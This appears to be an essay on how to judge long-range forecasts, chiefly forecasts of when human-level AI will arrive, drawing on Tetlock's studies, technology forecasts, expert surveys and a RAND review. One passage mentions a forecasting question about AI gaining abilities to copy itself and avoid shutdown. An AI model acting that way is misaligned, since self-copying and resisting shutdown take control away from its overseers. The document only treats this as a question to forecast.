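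On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. They also clearly beat the no-change forecast over 10 and 25 years. On borders, specialists and others scored nearly the same (0.097 and 0.092), and errors grew about two and a half times as fast over longer periods as they did on nuclear weapons. Accuracy therefore lasted longer on the subject where specialists already had an advantage at short range.

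That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to judge long-range forecasts by short-range records, but it compares only two topics. There were 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, they spent about a minute on each country, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and AI would not have met that criterion.

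The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists have the better record. But that record doesn't help anyone decide what to believe about 2097, because the two groups gave almost the same answer for that year.

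The specialists' lead also depends on the war not having happened. If war had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Someone who gives a sudden leap in AI a 1% chance every year will likewise have an excellent record until one happens.

### How older technology forecasts fared

Technology forecasts are closer to the case of AI, and some are now old enough to check. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including an adventure novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged which of the predicted technologies existed, and Kott and Perconti rated the overall accuracy as quite high.

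The scoring rules made a high score easier to get. They excluded statements that were too vague to assess, and they counted a technology as achieved if any developed country had a fully tested prototype, whether or not an army used it. The statements also covered only what would exist, so an enthusiast who predicted that every idea then under discussion would work might have scored well too.

Kott and Perconti also summarise three earlier studies, by Fye and colleagues, Albright, and Parente and Anderson-Parente.

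| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Judged right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | 1–10 | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology | 11 or more | 14% |
| Albright | Computing and communications | 33 | About 80% |
| Albright | All other fields | 33 | Under 50% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Mental health care | 30 | 72% |

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right if the actual wait for the event was within 30% of the predicted wait. A five-year forecast could therefore be off by a year and a half and still count as right, and a 20-year forecast could be off by six years. The long-range forecasts did much worse despite this wider margin. The 72% is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only 18 yes-or-no predictions, 13 of which were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

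Albright's result for computing may not carry over to AI, even though AI is a branch of computing, because computing had an unusually steady trend behind it. Moore's Law began as an observation about how fast chips improved, but the industry adopted it as a plan, which helped keep the trend steady. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies can aim for a certain number of transistors on a chip, but it is less clear how they would aim for human-level AI by a certain year.

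*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, concludes that one can't learn much from past long-range forecasts. Some are worded vaguely. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess program counts. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. And since hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts, forecasters had little reason to be careful.

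Recent forecasts with probabilities avoid some of these problems, but they can still mislead. niplav analysed forecasts from Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook. Forecasts made longer before a question resolved were slightly less accurate, but questions that took longer to resolve received slightly more accurate forecasts. All the correlations were close to zero. Perhaps people ask easier questions about the distant future. If so, good scores on those questions don't show that the distant future is easy to predict.

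How accurate long-range forecasts look also depends on whose forecasts are checked. *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a check on the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, which turned out neither great nor terrible. Karnofsky picked these science-fiction writers because they had thought about technologies somewhat like AI and weren't famous merely for having been right. The programmer Dan Luu instead took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a much harsher verdict.

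Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that experts' predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND. This is a good reason not to defer to a forecaster's credentials. It is weaker evidence that all such predictions are worthless, because until human-level AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be shown to be wrong.

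### What a change of mind is worth

People also judge forecasters by how steady their views are, so a date that jumps by a decade can look more like a guess than one that barely moves for years. The researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. RAND's review treats the general movement towards earlier dates as a strong signal, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it.

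The researchers had good reason to revise their forecasts. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and reached five milestones about six years earlier, on average, than respondents had expected. Anyone who noticed this should have brought their HLMI forecast forward by several years, and by more if they concluded that progress had permanently sped up.

But there is also good evidence that the researchers had no firm date in mind. Asking for probabilities instead of years moved the 2023 answer by 17 years, more than the shift between the surveys. The date for full automation of labour moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Over the same periods, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier, then another 13 years earlier. If respondents had a settled picture of how AI would develop, the two dates should have moved together.

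Three surveys are too few to separate these explanations, but a longer series could help. Forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to bring a date forward, they should do it today. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they reacted too little each time, while large swings without any news suggest guessing.

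The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to tracking how long-range forecasts change because it repeats its questions, and its revisions so far look moderate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53% between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The gap between the two groups' average ratings fell from 0.36 points to 0.17. Both groups may have learned from the same events, or the superforecasters may have read the experts' published answers and moved towards them.

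### Questions chosen to change minds

People who disagree about 2100 could look for an earlier event that would bring their views closer together. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks looking for one. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

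The worried group and the sceptics barely persuaded each other. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

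One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

An example shows why it is hard to do better. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give some event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the worried person will move to 6.2% and the sceptic to 3.4%, narrowing the gap between them from 24 points to about 3. If it doesn't, they will move to 29.7% and 0.4%, widening the gap to about 29. The expected gap is therefore 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points, the same as before.

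Two people who consider an event equally likely cannot expect its outcome to bring their views closer, and the worried and sceptical groups agree about much of the near future. Progress in many AI abilities, the subject of most forecasting contests, was not among the questions expected to bring them much closer. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

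### Predicting other forecasters

One of the most informative questions for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose using other people's opinions more systematically in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Organisers would randomly assign forecasters with good records to separate teams, and each team would predict the other's median answer. A team forecasting a pandemic 25 years away could get its score within days. If the teams can't collude, each should do best by working out the most reasonable answer, because it expects the other team to do the same.

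The method's weakness is that two teams with the same mistaken assumption will predict each other's forecasts very well. In 2021, for example, two teams of generalists might have agreed closely that the best score on the MATH benchmark would stay low for another year. The proposal therefore credits the method only where it also reduces noise or bias, or predicts measurable outcomes.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Good judges may see less danger, but the makeup of the group could also explain the result. More than half the participants were superforecasters, who gave low estimates to begin with. If participants assumed that others thought as they did, as people tend to, those with typical views would score well without any special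 insight. This would also explain why those most convinced of AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

We can also check whether a forecaster's answers for different periods are consistent, without knowing the outcome or needing a second team. If an event has the same chance *f* in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁵, so a 20% chance over five years implies 67% over 25. A forecaster who answers 20% for both periods has ignored the extra time.

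In the study of world politics, forecasters' answers differed from this formula by about eight percentage points on average. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists were both more consistent and more accurate, which would make consistency a useful sign of skill. Their regression gives little support to this, since expertise made no significant difference to how well answers fitted the formula (p = 0.31). The formula also assumes a constant risk, whereas the yearly chance of human-level AI should rise as the technology improves.

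Failing a consistency test is more informative than passing one. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public to give the chance of human extinction as odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower. People whose answers change that much can't have had a definite probability in mind. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested this. Passing proves little, because someone who gives HLMI no chance by any date is also consistent.

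### What the RAND review recommends

RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, proposes forecasting tournaments on milestones up to 24 months away. It recommends using them to keep separate track records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, and then giving more weight to the long-range forecasts of those that do best. It also recommends that outsiders test the most influential forecasting models by rebuilding each one independently, varying its assumptions to see which ones change the forecast date, and writing rival models with a different structure. One model to be tested is Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which uses the human brain as a guide to how much computing power human-level AI will need.

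There is a strong case for checking forecasting models for mistakes, because people can find them today without waiting for AGI. The published graph for *AI 2027*, for example, contained an error. Finding such mistakes doesn't show that the corrected date is right, but it removes some reasons for believing a wrong one.

The case for weighting people's forecasts by their short-range accuracy is much weaker. According to the review, extending such weights to distant questions is an open problem. In the 2022 tournament, accurate and inaccurate participants made similar forecasts for 2100, so weighting them by accuracy would have barely changed the combined forecast.

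Forecasters also need time to build a useful record, because it takes many questions and a 24-month question asked now resolves at the end of 2028. According to the review, some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, the records would come too late. If AGI is decades away, there is time to build records, but skill at two-year questions would have to extend to forecasts over a much longer period.

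Some of the review's evidence is weaker than it appears. The review gives the shift towards earlier dates a "high" robustness rating, but according to a note under the table, the ratings cover how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts. The signal's independence is also doubtful, because the same chapter warns that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

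The review also contains at least two mistakes. It credits machine-learning researchers with better calibration in the second year of Steinhardt's benchmark contests, although none had registered a forecast in the first. It also describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, although the survey question was only about when automation would be feasible. This second mistake makes the 69-year gap between the survey's two dates look like a reasonable allowance for slow adoption, when it is mostly an inconsistency. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked the facts and citations.
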